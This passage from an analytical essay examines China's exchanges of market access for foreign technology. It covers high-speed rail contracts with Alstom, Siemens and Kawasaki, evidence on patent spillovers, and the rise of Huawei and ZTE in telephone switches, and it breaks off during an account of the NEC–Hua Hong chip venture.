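| Bombardier (Canada) | Sifang (CSR) | 40 | $700 million, of which $382 million for Bombardier |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | Sifang (CSR) | 60 | 9.3 billion yuan |
| Siemens (Germany) | Tangshan (CNR) | 60 | €669 million |

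The values come from Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006), Bombardier, Barrett for Kawasaki, and a Bloomberg report quoted by China Digital Times for Siemens. They are not strictly comparable, because some cover a whole order and others probably cover only the foreign firm's part. Sixty trains at 250 million yuan each would cost 15 billion yuan, more than twice the Siemens contract, so if both figures are right, most of the money went to Chinese factories.

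Executives at Siemens and Kawasaki told reporters that they feared a competitor would sign if they did not, which is the situation in which the acceptance formula most clearly favours signing. They also underestimated how fast China would catch up. A Japanese executive familiar with the 2004 deal said the consortium knew it might give China a start in the industry but could not imagine that pace.

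### What the foreign firms handed over

Economists rarely know what a technology-transfer contract contains, but the *China Railway Yearbooks* recorded many of the rail contracts. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) draws on official reports and interviews with engineers to list four elements the contracts usually included: joint work to adapt the foreign train to Chinese conditions, access to its blueprints, instructions for manufacturing it, and training for engineers.

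Under its contract, Alstom was to supply three finished trains, then six as kits for assembly in China, and then help Changchun build 51, with local content reaching 65% in the last batch. According to Fondazione Italia Cina (2011), Changchun learned to make the body and the bogies (the frames that hold the wheels), Sifang the control systems, and a factory called Yongji the motors and power converters. Alstom trained over 500 people and handed over more than 25,000 documents, according to ITIF, and it helped find and develop Chinese suppliers. Assembling imported kits, which had been the whole business of the 1980s car ventures, was only a short stage with a fixed end in this contract, and the ministry shortened it further by having four of the six kit trains made in China.

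The foreign firms withheld the principles behind their designs and the supporting data. Lin and colleagues say Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains. A factory with only a blueprint can copy a bogie but will struggle to adapt it to higher speeds or different track.

Changchun soon ran into this problem. Its new trains suffered repeated fractures where the wheels met the rails, and its engineers could not find the cause in what Alstom had given them. Professors at Southwest Jiaotong University modeled how the wheels and rails moved against each other and used the model to change the design, which ended the fractures. ITIF reports that the ministry ran Alstom's trains at 250 km/h instead of the recommended 200 and skipped recommended maintenance, which may have made the fractures worse.

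In 2010 China was still importing the most sophisticated high-speed rail components, such as traction motors and signalling systems. DW's *Full Speed Ahead* (2009) reported that Siemens would receive €750 million for its share of 100 new trains, including electrical equipment and chassis. Siemens supplied the traction components, bogies and train control system for a Chinese-built 350 km/h train that entered service on the Beijing–Shanghai route in late 2010.

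These sales stayed roughly flat while China's high-speed rail market almost quadrupled. According to press figures that ITIF quotes, foreign firms had about 70% of a $6.3 billion market in 2002, or about $4.4 billion, and 15–20% of a $23 billion market in 2010, or between $3.5 billion and $4.6 billion.

### From 200 to 350 km/h

Chinese factories were producing the foreign designs within about three years, and then began to modify them. CSR's president said the group began making a 350 km/h train in December 2007. Sifang had received a design meant for about 200 km/h and had to compete with Changchun for orders, so it developed a faster train, which became the CRH380A of 2010.

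Accounts differ on how much Sifang had changed the imported technology. Luo Bin, a senior engineer there, said that the company had absorbed it between 2004 and 2006 and that the new train had nothing to do with Japan's. Zhou Yimin, a former deputy director of the ministry's high-speed department, said in 2011 that the essential technology was still foreign and that the trains went faster by "eating into the safety tolerances" of the originals. Neither was neutral, since Luo was defending his employer's claim to export rights and Zhou was criticising a minister who had just lost his post. After Liu's removal that year, the ministry lowered the speed of Alstom's trains to 200 km/h. In July 2011 a collision between two high-speed trains at Wenzhou killed 40 people. The collision was a reason to doubt the haste of the programme, but on its own it is weak evidence about who designed the trains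 or how well they were designed.

The government had meanwhile begun to fund research into why the imported designs worked, which the transfers had not taught. In February 2008 the Ministry of Railways and the Ministry of Science and Technology signed a plan to develop trains for speeds of 350 km/h and above, with Chinese patents and exports as further aims. According to Barrett, the science ministry contributed nearly 10 billion yuan, and the plan involved 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres. Of the 55 rail projects that China's natural science foundation sponsored from 2008 to 2010, 33 aimed to absorb imported technology or build on it.

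The result was a 350 km/h train built to Chinese technical standards, which became known as the "Fuxing". Chen and Tang date its launch to 2015, while ITIF dates its public debut to 2016. CSR had ended its partnership with Kawasaki in 2008 and kept developing trains, which showed that the industry could survive losing a foreign partner. Developing a new generation to its own standards is the third step of domestic capability, which the big state-owned carmakers never clearly reached in petrol cars. Chinese firms also replaced some of the foreign components, including the power chips that control a train's motors.

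ITIF disputes that Chinese train makers have reached the frontier. CRRC, formed when CSR and CNR merged in 2015, held only 10 of the rail patents that the European Patent Office granted between 2011 and 2017, while Alstom and Bombardier together held 139. The comparison understates CRRC's abilities, because the company sold very little in Europe in those years and had little reason to patent there. But it does suggest that CRRC's success rests on its home market, where ITIF estimates that the company has about 95% of high-speed rail.

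### What happened to patents

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much new invention the imported technology caused, using patents at the Chinese patent office sorted by city, year and field of technology. Patents of every kind were rising fast in China, and the cities with train factories were larger and richer than others. A simple comparison of before and after, or of one city with another, would therefore overstate the effect of the rail contracts.

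Their answer is a triple-difference design, which compares growth along three lines: before and after 2004, between cities that received the technology and cities that did not, and between rail-related fields and all others. The averages in their 2016 draft make the logic visible:

| Average patents per city | 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail fields, receiving cities | 63 | 384 | 6.13 times |
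| Rail fields, other cities | 12 | 53 | 4.55 times |
| Other fields, receiving cities | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.59 times |
| Other fields, other cities | 243 | 858 | 3.54 times |

In rail fields, receiving cities grew 1.35 times as fast as other cities (6.13 ÷ 4.55). In other fields, the two groups grew at nearly the same pace (3.59 ÷ 3.54 = 1.01). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a rise of about 33% that neither the city nor the field explains on its own.

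Lin and colleagues' full calculation covers all the years, separates the fields much more finely and allows each city and field its own trend. It gives a rise of 42%. When they leave out patents from the train makers that received the technology and from 1,172 certified railway suppliers, 20% remains, which they read as spillover to firms outside the industry. They also picked fields at random a hundred times and reran the calculation, and only three of these runs showed a significant rise. (The exact percentages are less firm than they look. The 42% is really 0.423 on a logarithmic scale, which would normally mean about 53%, and a great many combinations of city, field and year contain no patents at all.)

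Much of the spillover seems to have come through universities. The researchers found that firms outside the rail industry patented more in the 63 cities where universities had already patented in relevant fields before the transfer. In other cities, the train makers still patented more, but other firms hardly did. The researchers suggest that CSR and CNR took their problems to university engineers, who then applied what they learned to other work. The Changchun fractures fit this account. But the government also funded rail research at those universities from 2008, which may explain part of the effect.

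The same difficulty applies to the main result. The cities that received foreign technology in 2004 were also the ones whose factories received the orders for the largest railway programme in the world. A train maker with large orders and a research budget would have patented more even using its own technology. Excluding suppliers partly addresses this, but the design cannot separate the effect of foreign technology on the train makers from the effect of their orders. The 42% is therefore best read as the combined effect of the technology, orders and research funding. Rail patents also grew more than fourfold in cities that received no foreign technology, so most of the growth had other causes.

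The 2016 draft and the published article differ on how far the knowledge spread. The draft found no extra patents in cities closer to the receiving ones. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), reports significant spillovers to nearby firms, which gained in patents, productivity and revenue. The later finding should take precedence. In both versions, firms working on similar technology gained most, and the published one adds that technological similarity mattered more than supplying the rail industry. The 42% and 20% figures come from the draft and do not appear in the published abstract.

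The ministry had negotiated for trains, and the three researchers write in an article for LSE that Chinese policymakers had not necessarily expected any of these spillovers.

### Did the ministry make the difference?

Chen and Tang argue that rail, unlike the car industry, had a "pilot agency", a single body strong enough to make everyone else cooperate. The Ministry of Railways could tell regional railways what to buy, set technical standards, and bring in universities through the science ministry. It allowed three factories to make high-speed trains, had them compete on technical goals, and more or less guaranteed them a net profit of about 15%, which paid for research.

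In the car industry, authority moved between an industry association, a state company and several offices too junior to command anyone. When the central government named a handful of favoured car producers, other local governments set up their own, as the city of Wuhu did when it secretly founded Chery. With so many Chinese carmakers looking for foreign partners, the foreign firms could choose among them, the reverse of what happened to Siemens in rail. Chen and Tang conclude that a powerful pilot agency is a *necessary* condition for industrial policy to succeed.

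The bargaining part of this argument is convincing. The rail suppliers had one customer while the carmakers had many, and the rail suppliers accepted tougher terms, as one would expect. But much of the rail ministry's bargaining power came from the product. A single operator buys a railway's trains, whereas households buy cars, so no ministry could have withheld payment for millions of Volkswagens until the Chinese partner had learned to design one. A better car ministry could have limited the number of ventures and demanded Chinese brands, but it could not have become the only buyer.

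The ministry's own history is a further difficulty. The ministry had at least as much control over the industry in the 1990s, when it still owned the factories, and it produced the Blue Arrow and the China Star. Chen and Tang count the China Star among the ministry's achievements, but the ministry abandoned the train. The change in 2004 was the arrival of foreign designs and of orders large enough to attract four suppliers. The ministry took purchasing away from the regional bureaus only in 2005, after the first contracts but in time for the negotiations with Siemens.

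The claim that a single commanding agency is necessary is the weakest part of the argument. Chen and Tang's verdict on cars concerns petrol models. China's electric-car makers succeeded under the same tangle of agencies and local governments, and Chery, which Wuhu founded in defiance of the plan, became the country's leading car exporter. Electric cars did have strong central support, but it came as subsidies and targets from several ministries rather than from one commanding agency. Two industries are also too few to show what every industry needs. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that one disciplined buyer can obtain much more technology than many competing buyers when the state buys a complex product from a few sellers.

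Alstom transferred high-speed rail technology to South Korea before it did so to China, and ITIF now lists the Korean firm Hyundai Rotem among the main train makers outside China. Korea's market is far smaller than China's, so market size may matter less than having a few capable local engineers and one determined customer.

Because nobody could overrule the railway ministry, it could force Siemens to cut its price, but it could also make expensive mistakes and run trains faster than their makers advised. It built on credit, and by September 2019 the state company that took over its railways owed $787 billion. More than 60% of high-speed operators lost at least $100 million each in 2018. The World Bank nevertheless estimated the network's economic return at 8% a year as of 2015, which is good for public works. The debt paid for a transport system, with the train industry as a by-product,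 and few countries could justify that debt for the industry alone.

### Kawasaki's complaint

Kawasaki had expected its technology to stay in China. After ending the partnership, CSR kept building trains derived from Kawasaki's and prepared to export them. In June 2011 China announced 21 international patent applications that, according to ITIF, drew on Kawasaki's technology. Kawasaki's former chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, said that the Chinese government had promised to use the technology only in China, and that Kawasaki would sue if China violated the company's rights.

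Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*, reports that Kawasaki had dropped the plan and regretted the partnership. Harada Takuma, who had worked on the project, told him that the licence allowed the blueprints and know-how to be used only within China. "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe," he said. By then Chinese firms were offering trains abroad at about half the Japanese price.

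Cao Jianlin, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called Kawasaki's accusation of copying "nonsense" in an interview reproduced by CNIPA, China's patent office, in *IPR Fears Won't Derail Bullet Train Exports*. He said Chinese companies had bought the trains and paid the transfer fees under legitimate contracts, and that if Kawasaki believed the accusation, it should have gone to court instead of to the press.

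Cao's answer does not quite address Kawasaki's complaint. Kawasaki did not deny that China had paid for the technology, but said the payment covered its use only inside China. The dispute therefore depends on whether the later trains were still Kawasaki's technology. Under patent law, CSR could patent its own later inventions but not what it had received, and the ministry maintained that reworking the design had made the product Chinese. Kawasaki thought the new trains differed little from its own apart from their paint, interiors and stronger propulsion system. No court has compared the two, and the contracts are not public.

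Cao had a point about the lawsuit, but a supplier can have reasons other than a weak case for not suing. Kawasaki would have been suing companies owned by the world's largest buyer of trains. The Chinese side also had some doubts, since press reports in 2010 described a team of lawyers and officials that the ministry had formed to find out how exposed its firms would be to claims abroad.

Kawasaki had, or believed it had, the China-only limit that Prescott describes, but could not enforce it once its partner had changed the design. So a territorial limit is better at restricting the use of an existing design than the use of the skills to develop a new one. Kawasaki's losses abroad were smaller than it feared. As of ITIF's report, CRRC had won no high-speed contract in the European Union beyond three trains for a Czech operator, which run at no more than 160 km/h. The larger loss was in China,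 where foreign firms say the market has been effectively closed to them since about 2010.

### The cost to foreign research

Train makers pay for research out of sales, so lost sales can mean fewer inventions. ITIF tried to quantify this effect. It starts from an estimate that CRRC now has about 70% of the world market, Alstom and Siemens 10% each, Kawasaki 7.5% and Hitachi 2.5%. It then considers two scenarios for a fairer market. In one, CRRC has 15% and the four foreign firms split the rest in roughly the same proportions as they split the Chinese market in 2002. In the milder one, CRRC has 40%.

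If CRRC had held a 15% share, the foreign firms would have spent an extra $1.06 billion on research between 2015 and 2019, a rise of 164%, and obtained 13 more American patents. If it had held 40%, they would have spent an extra $561 million and obtained nine more patents. The percentage increases in patents, 217% and 150%, are large because the baseline is only about six patents.

The estimate depends on assumed market shares that the calculation does not test. A share from 2002, when Chinese firms made almost no high-speed trains, is a poor guide to what they would have sold fifteen years later, even under fair rules. ITIF also holds the size of the market fixed, but if the ministry had paid what Siemens first asked, it might have built fewer lines and bought fewer trains. The calculation also assumes that research rises in proportion to sales, which is reasonable for small changes but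 doubtful for a firm whose sales suddenly triple.

ITIF's estimate leaves out CRRC's own research. In 2019 CRRC spent 5.3% of its revenue on research, compared with Alstom's 3.6%, and its revenue was more than three times as large. ITIF regards much of this spending as duplication of what foreign firms already knew. That is probably true of the early years, when the explicit aim was to absorb imported designs, but it is harder to argue for 2019, when CRRC was developing trains to its own standards. ITIF's case is strongest on the money that foreign firms lost, but its estimate does not establish that the world ended up with less railway research.

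## Telephone switches: Shanghai Bell and its Chinese rivals

In the 1980s China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications controlled telephones much as the railway ministry controlled trains. It ran the network and, through a holding company called the Posts and Telecommunications Industry Corporation (PTIC), owned the factories that supplied it. PTIC was the Chinese partner in Shanghai Bell, the industry's first joint venture and by the 1990s the largest maker of information-technology equipment in China. But the firms that later sold telephone equipment around the world were Huawei and ZTE, which developed their switches without a foreign partner and did not belong to the ministry. As with BYD and Geely in cars, it is hard to say how much they owed to other firms' deals exchanging market access for technology.

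### What a switch does, and why China wanted its own

A telephone switch is the machine in an exchange that connects one caller's line to another's. Operators once did this by hand, with plugs and cords. Step-by-step switches later did it with metal arms that moved as the caller dialled, and crossbar switches then did it by closing contacts on a grid of bars. A digital switch turns the voice into numbers, and a computer program decides where to send them, so a phone company can add services by changing the software. Digital switching also moved most of the engineering into chips and code, which turned out to help latecomers.

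In 1980 China had 0.3 telephones per 100 people. *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization* (Tan 2003) describes a network that still ran on step-by-step, crossbar and even manual switches while Western countries were installing digital ones. Chinese factories could make telephones and some parts, but not digital switches. At the end of 1982 Fujian province installed the country's first digital switch, an F-150 imported from Fujitsu of Japan.

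China could have kept importing switches, but the bill would have come to nearly $2 billion a year. It added more than 10 million lines a year in the 1990s, and foreign designs cost $170–200 per line early in that decade. Smith-Gillespie (2001), in *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*, describes the ministry's plan as importing switches, setting up joint ventures and funding Chinese research at the same time. The research built some of the absorptive capacity that the imports and joint ventures needed.

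### What Shanghai Bell received

Shanghai Bell's foreign partner was Bell Telephone Manufacturing, a Belgian company that then belonged to the American group ITT and later to Alcatel of France. The venture was set up in 1984, after long negotiations between the Chinese and Belgian governments, and began production in 1985. According to Shen's *System-12* (1999), China's central government played an important role in finding the partner. China's 1979 joint-venture law required foreign partners to bring advanced technology, but officials offered a stronger, commercial inducement by linking joint ventures to equipment contracts, a policy they called "combining technology transfer with trade".

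The product, System-12, was a modern digital switch, so the venture started from a much better position than the car ventures of the time. Shen calls the transfer "wholesale". The Chinese side first learned assembly and testing, then how to make circuit boards and control quality. It also obtained a method for making some of the chips. The Belgian company brought in large-scale chip production through Shanghai Belling, a further joint venture with Shanghai Bell.

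Chinese engineers made their largest contribution in software. Every country's telephone network has its own rules for numbering, billing and signalling, so the maker has to adapt a switch to work in each one. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu, 2007) reports that Chinese engineers did 80% of this adaptation for System-12 because they knew the local network better. By 1998 Shanghai Bell had made 33 million lines, about a quarter of all the switches sold in China. It bought 74% of its components and did 90% of its software development locally.

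This is good evidence for the first two steps of domestic capability, producing a design and adapting it, but there is much less evidence for the third. Liu found that multinationals usually withheld their key technology, and that their research centres in China had little contact with their joint ventures. Tan adds that they were more willing to hand over a product once its profit margins were falling, because by then they were relying on newer products.

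Smith-Gillespie interviewed managers at another large joint venture, which he does not name. Chinese investors owned most of the company, and it made all of its product locally. Its Chinese managers saw growing demand for new kinds of equipment, but they had never run a programme to develop a new product, so they needed the foreign partner to supply one. The partner was still deciding whether to sell those products through this venture or set up a different one. Majority ownership did not help the Chinese side much, because the foreign partner controlled what the company could make next.

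### The HJD-04

Meanwhile, Chinese engineers had been trying to design their own switch. One of the ministry's research institutes finished the DS-2000 in 1986 but could not turn it into a commercial product. In 1989 PTIC tried again and signed a contract with an army engineering institute in Zhengzhou. A ministry factory in Luoyang, which made the older crossbar switches, joined them.

The chief engineer, whom Liu calls Mr Wu, had worked for years with the imported Fujitsu switch and had also designed computers. Fujitsu's switch put control in one central processor, whereas System-12 spread it over many. Wu's team combined ideas from both with more recent advances in computer design. They finished the HJD-04, which had up to 32 identical, independent modules, in November 1991. It went on sale at about $100 per line, 40–50% less than foreign designs.

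The ministry approved the HJD-04 for its own network in 1993 and let many factories make it. The factories soon had too much capacity and began undercutting one another, so in 1995 the government merged nine of them with some research institutes into a company called Great Dragon. Other Chinese switches followed quickly. Datang, which grew out of the ministry's research institutes, brought out a faster model. ZTE, whose first shareholders included a factory under the aerospace ministry, launched a switch for rural areas in 1993.

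Ren Zhengfei, a former army officer, founded Huawei in 1987 to sell imported switches. Most Chinese manufacturers were looking for a foreign partner, but Huawei chose to do its own research, according to *Open Innovation at Huawei* (Jaisingh, Kim and colleagues, 2017). It started with five researchers, who failed repeatedly and used up all the company's profits. In 1991 they produced a small analogue switch by taking apart an imported one. Huawei then hired engineers who had worked on the HJD-04, and in 1993 it launched a digital switch for 2,000 lines. A 10,000-line version followed in 1995, according to *Catch-up Strategy of an Emerging Firm in an Emerging Country* (Joo, Oh and Lee, 2016).

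Figures that Smith-Gillespie reproduces from a market research firm show how fast the market changed. These are shares of all the lines shipped in China:

| Supplier | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatel, mainly through Shanghai Bell | 35% | 34% | 22% |
| Six other foreign firms and their ventures | 42% | 31% | 36% |
| Huawei | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| Great Dragon | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| ZTE | 2% | 4% | 8% |
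| Datang | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The four Chinese firms doubled their combined share in two years, from 21% to 41%. (Accounts differ on when Huawei took the lead. Joo and colleagues put it first in 1998, but these figures have Alcatel slightly ahead that year, and Liu still ranks Shanghai Bell above Huawei in 2001.)

### Three causes, and a fourth

The best-known explanation comes from Mu and Lee (2005), in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*. They credit the bargain itself, because knowledge spread from Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04 team and to Huawei. They also point to government support for the Chinese makers and to a split market, in which foreign firms sold to the cities and left the countryside to others. All three clearly happened, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

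Shanghai Bell's rivals could have learned from it. It ran maintenance centres around the country, circulated technical information about System-12 and trained many engineers. PTIC co-owned the venture and commissioned the HJD-04, so it could carry knowledge from one to the other. But the HJD-04's chief engineer had learned on a Fujitsu switch that China had simply bought. In a survey from the late 1990s, Chinese firms named information about foreign products, exhibitions and specialist journals as their most important sources of technology. A country that only imported switches would have had all of these, although fewer of its engineers would have known the machines well.

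The link to Huawei and ZTE is weaker still. Smith-Gillespie thought it unlikely that joint ventures had any direct effect on what the two firms could do. But his evidence came largely from interviews in January 2001, and managers at Huawei and ZTE had reason to credit their own laboratories. His conclusion also allows for an indirect effect through the HJD-04 engineers Huawei hired, but nobody has measured that effect the way Bai and colleagues measured learning among carmakers. Most likely, Shanghai Bell helped China design its first successful switch some years sooner, and Huawei benefited indirectly.

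The neglected rural market explains more of the Chinese firms' success. Foreign firms had designed their switches for rich countries and sold them mainly to big Chinese cities, at prices that small towns and counties could not pay. A county exchange needed only a cheap switch for a few thousand lines, and Huawei and ZTE both earned money selling these while they learned to build larger ones.

The network's design also helped the Chinese manufacturers enter the market. It had six levels, from international exchanges down to villages, and all of the switches communicated through an open standard called Signalling System No. 7. A county could therefore buy a Huawei switch and connect it to the existing Alcatel or Siemens switches at higher levels.

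Liu gives the market the most weight, and he has a good argument against the other two causes. China also offered its market for technology in cars, and the government promoted that industry at least as hard, but Chinese carmakers still lagged badly in the mid-2000s, so something else must have made the difference in switches. The later history of cars tends to support him, since private carmakers also started with cheap models under their own names. They took longer, probably because a carmaker cannot buy an engine designer's experience as easily as a switch maker can buy chips.

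The government provided support through tariffs on imported equipment, a policy of buying local products, and loans. State banks gave Huawei 3.9 billion yuan in buyer's credit, which customers could use to pay for its products, and another 3.5 billion in credit that it could draw on itself. Together these came to 7.4 billion yuan, not far short of Huawei's 1998 revenue of about 9 billion. The money surely helped Huawei to grow, but in Joo and colleagues' account, the support sped up sales of a switch that Huawei had already developed.

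The state was also poor at picking winners. Great Dragon had the first successful design and the ministry's backing, but by 2001 it had fallen to last among the four Chinese firms. Former employees blamed its complicated governance and wasted resources. It also disputed ownership of the technology with the army institute.

This leaves a fourth cause, the firms' own research. Huawei spent 10–15% of its sales on research for most of its early history, a large share for a company selling cheap switches to county towns. A switch maker can buy standard chips and modules abroad, so Huawei could concentrate on the software and on making the parts work together. As its engineers improved, they could design more of the parts themselves. Texas Instruments and Motorola set up laboratories inside both Huawei and ZTE and supplied chip-design tools, and IBM taught Huawei how to manage product development.

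China's market also attracted these suppliers, but their agreements were not market-access bargains. They wanted to sell chips and services, and a customer that could design products using their chips would buy more of them. The suppliers therefore had an incentive to help customers learn to design, while a joint-venture partner had an incentive not to.

### Locked out of mobile networks

Mobile networks are a useful test of these explanations, because Huawei and ZTE already had their skills, research budgets and government backing when they entered that market. In 1994 China introduced GSM, the European standard for second-generation (2G) digital mobile phones. Five years later Chinese firms had only 3% of the market for the base stations and switches that run such networks, while their share of ordinary telephone switches was rising toward 43%.

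GSM differed from ordinary switches in two ways. It suited Chinese customers well, so there was no obvious gap for a cheaper product. It was also partly closed. The link between a base station and the controller that manages it followed no open standard, so an operator that bought one supplier's controllers had to buy that supplier's base stations too. Motorola, Nokia and Ericsson had built the first networks and kept the orders that followed. Spillovers and state support continued, so the different outcome in GSM is fairly strong evidence that the neglected market and the open network explained much of the Chinese firms' earlier success in ordinary switches.

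The two firms looked for other gaps. ZTE sold equipment for PHS, a cheap Japanese system that the multinationals ignored. PHS had 57 million Chinese users by September 2004. Huawei supplied two-thirds of the equipment for text messages. Li, Capone and Malerba (2019), in *The long march to catch-up*, built a computer model of the industry in which segmented markets shelter latecomers and new technology gives them a chance to break in. Such a model can only show that this explanation could work, but the explanation fits what the two firms did.

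Trading market access for technology still had some use. In 2000 Qualcomm, the American company that held the key patents on CDMA, a rival 2G system, licensed its technology to Huawei, ZTE and Datang, partly because the Chinese market was so large. The licence did not guarantee orders. When the operator China Unicom invited bids for a CDMA network in 2001, Motorola won the largest part, ZTE won a small one and Huawei won nothing. Huawei turned to foreign customers, who provided about 60% of its sales by 2005.

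### A home-grown 3G standard

The government took a different lesson from the failure in GSM. It concluded that foreign standards kept Chinese firms out and that China should have its own standard for the third generation (3G). As with the HJD-04, the idea came from engineers who already knew foreign technology. Chen Wei, who worked for Motorola, and Xu Guanhan, at the University of Texas at Austin, had been looking since 1994 for a way around Qualcomm's patents. In 1995 they set up a joint venture with the ministry's research academy, which later became part of Datang. Their system, TD-SCDMA, sent and received on the same frequencies, alternating between the two.

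In May 2000 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body that coordinates telephone standards, accepted TD-SCDMA as one of the world's 3G standards on the basis of simulation results alone. Datang still had to build a working network and needed a partner with money, which it eventually found in Siemens. The national standard was partly German, since Siemens held 21.6% of the 148 patents related to the underlying method in one count.

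In 2002 the government set aside radio frequencies, put in 700 million yuan and organised an alliance of manufacturers. It also pressed Datang to share its work with the others at a low price. According to Liu, Datang had spent about two billion yuan on research, mostly from state bank loans, and received 50 million for its code and documents. Huawei and ZTE joined the alliance but earned their 3G income abroad from the two foreign standards.

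China did not license 3G networks until 2009, when China Mobile had to build its network on TD-SCDMA. Joo and colleagues credit the standard with helping Chinese firms innovate on their own. They may be right, but Huawei was already winning European 3G contracts with a foreign standard in 2004. Liu disagrees with Shan and Jolly about whether Chinese firms followed foreign firms or leapfrogged them in ordinary switches, but both papers conclude that leapfrogging is the harder way to catch up.

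### Did Huawei overtake Ericsson with different technology?

Huawei's first 3G customer in Western Europe, the Dutch operator Telfort, chose it over Ericsson in 2004. Huawei offered a compact base station that could be added to Telfort's existing sites, which cut the cost of owning the network by a third. Huawei's revenue passed Ericsson's in 2012. Joo and colleagues used patents to study whether Huawei had overtaken Ericsson by copying its technology or by developing different technology.

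They first checked that Huawei and Ericsson worked in the same fields. They calculated the share of each firm's patents in each field of technology and scored how closely the two sets of shares matched, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. Huawei and Ericsson scored 0.912, compared with an average of 0.75 for American manufacturers in the same sector. The two firms were therefore close rivals, and any difference between them had to lie within those fields.

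They also examined citations, the references in a patent to earlier inventions it builds on. If Huawei were mostly copying, a large share of its citations should have pointed to Ericsson. In European patents filed between 2000 and 2010, that share fell over time. Huawei's patents also drew more on recent inventions and scientific papers than Ericsson's did, and later patents cited Huawei's more often on average. From the mid-2000s, Huawei filed about as many European patents as Ericsson, so it is hard to argue that it was still submitting only its best ideas.

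This is decent evidence that Huawei was no longer an imitator, but it doesn't show that Huawei won because its technology was different. Patent examiners add many of the citations in European patents, so the citations are a poor record of what Huawei's engineers had studied. Ericsson also hardly cited Huawei throughout the period, which would be surprising if Huawei's inventions had become better than Ericsson's in the same fields. The researchers take this as a sign that the two firms were developing different technologies. It could equally mean that Huawei's patents mattered less to its main competitor than the average citation count suggests.

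Comparing total revenue also overstates Huawei's position against Ericsson, because Huawei's figure included mobile phones, which brought in 22% of its sales in 2012, while Ericsson had moved its phones into a joint venture with Sony in 2001. In 2013 Huawei reported $39.4 billion and Ericsson $35.4 billion. If phones were still 22% of Huawei's sales, the rest came to about $31 billion, so Ericsson was still ahead outside phones.

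### Why Brazil and India did not follow

China was one of several developing countries that set out to make digital switches. Lee, Mani and Mu (2012), in *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry*, compare it with Brazil, India and Korea. Public laboratories in those three countries all designed working switches. Korea then built a strong equipment industry, while foreign firms took over most of the market in Brazil and India.

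India is the most instructive case because its laboratory developed switching technology that Mani (2005), in *The dragon vs. the elephant*, calls state-of-the-art. The government passed the designs to public and private manufacturers, but these had no research departments, and the laboratory lacked strategic direction. When the technology changed, the manufacturers had nothing new to sell, and affiliates of multinationals came to dominate the industry.

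Great Dragon's history is similar to India's. A public institute designed the HJD-04, a group of state factories made it, and the company declined when it needed a successor to that switch. If China had relied on that route alone, its result might have looked like India's, but it also had Huawei and ZTE, which employed their own engineers. In Korea, a public institute led the development of a switch called the TDX, but Samsung and other manufacturers took part in the work and could continue it afterwards. Brazil's state telephone company designed a family of switches called Trópico and had local firms make them. After Brazil opened its market and privatised the company in the 1990s, those firms lost ground to foreign suppliers.

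Education is a tempting explanation, but the figures for people aged 25 and over that Li and Lazonick (2022) give in *China's Development Path* do not fit it neatly:

| 1980 | Average years of schooling | Completed higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 7.3 | 6.6% |
| China | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| Brazil | 2.6 | 3.7% |
| India | 1.9 | 1.5% |

China had more basic schooling than Brazil or India but the smallest share of graduates of the four. Its universities favoured engineering in the 1980s while India's favoured science, which probably helped China. Its population was also so large that even a small share meant many graduates. A company can design a switch with a few hundred good engineers. India had enough of them, but they worked in a laboratory that sold nothing, while the manufacturers that dealt with customers had none.

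Four countries are too few to isolate one cause, and they differed in market size as well as policy. But owning a good design was not enough in India and Brazil, and Korea succeeded without a market as large as China's, as it did in rail.

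## Semiconductors and airliners: partnerships in two harder industries

Huawei and ZTE caught up so fast partly because they bought many of the chips in their telephone switches abroad. Making chips proved much harder. China offered foreign firms access to its market in return for chipmaking skills in the 1990s and for a processor design in 2016, and it struck a similar bargain for airliners in 1985. Each deal produced something, but none took Chinese firms to the frontier, so they are a useful check on conclusions drawn only from trains and telephones.

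### NEC and Hua Hong

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry rates a fab by the smallest feature it can make, which in the 1990s was less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre).

China had already spent heavily on fabs with little success. By 1985 state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, and only one factory met its targets, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). In 1990 the government chose Huajing, a state firm in Wuxi, as its national chipmaker, with technology from the American company that became Lucent. The project took eight years, so the plant was out of date when it opened. Lucent trained the staff and gave them a library of ready-made circuit designs, but Huajing's engineers did not know what to design with it, and the fab stood almost empty.

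The government tried again in 1996 with a new state company, Hua Hong, and a budget of 9.6 billion yuan. Hua Hong's president told Sanford (1997), in *China's major foundry*, that he wanted to make chips for smart cards, telephones and air conditioners and was still looking for a foreign partner. China preferred NEC of Japan to the American bidders, IBM and Rockwell, partly because the United States was then strict about exports of chipmaking equipment.

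NEC paid $200 million for 28.6% of the joint venture, and Hua Hong paid $500 million for the rest. NEC was to run the plant for five years and promised to keep it profitable. NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. Chinese officials pressed for an early start, and production began seven months ahead of schedule, Tech Monitor reported. The plant made memory chips with 0.35-micron features, which leading firms had been making since about 1994.

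The hurry and the promise of profits hindered learning, because the quickest way to run a new fab is to bring in people who already know how. People who dealt with the venture said that NEC trained each Chinese engineer in a narrow task and nobody to fit the tasks together. In 2003 the plant's engineers told a potential customer that they could not run the 0.35-micron process without their colleagues in Japan. Hua Hong owned more than two-thirds of the company, but, as in telephone equipment, the majority stake did not give it control of the technology.

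NEC was also losing its lead. Hajime Sasaki, who ran its chip business from 1992 to 1999, recalls in a memoir published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan that the business peaked in 1995. By 1998 Samsung led in mass production and Taiwanese firms led in custom chips. NEC still planned to spend 35 billion yen to expand the Shanghai plant's capacity by half, according to CERNET (2001), but the memory market collapsed and the venture lost 700 million yuan in one year.

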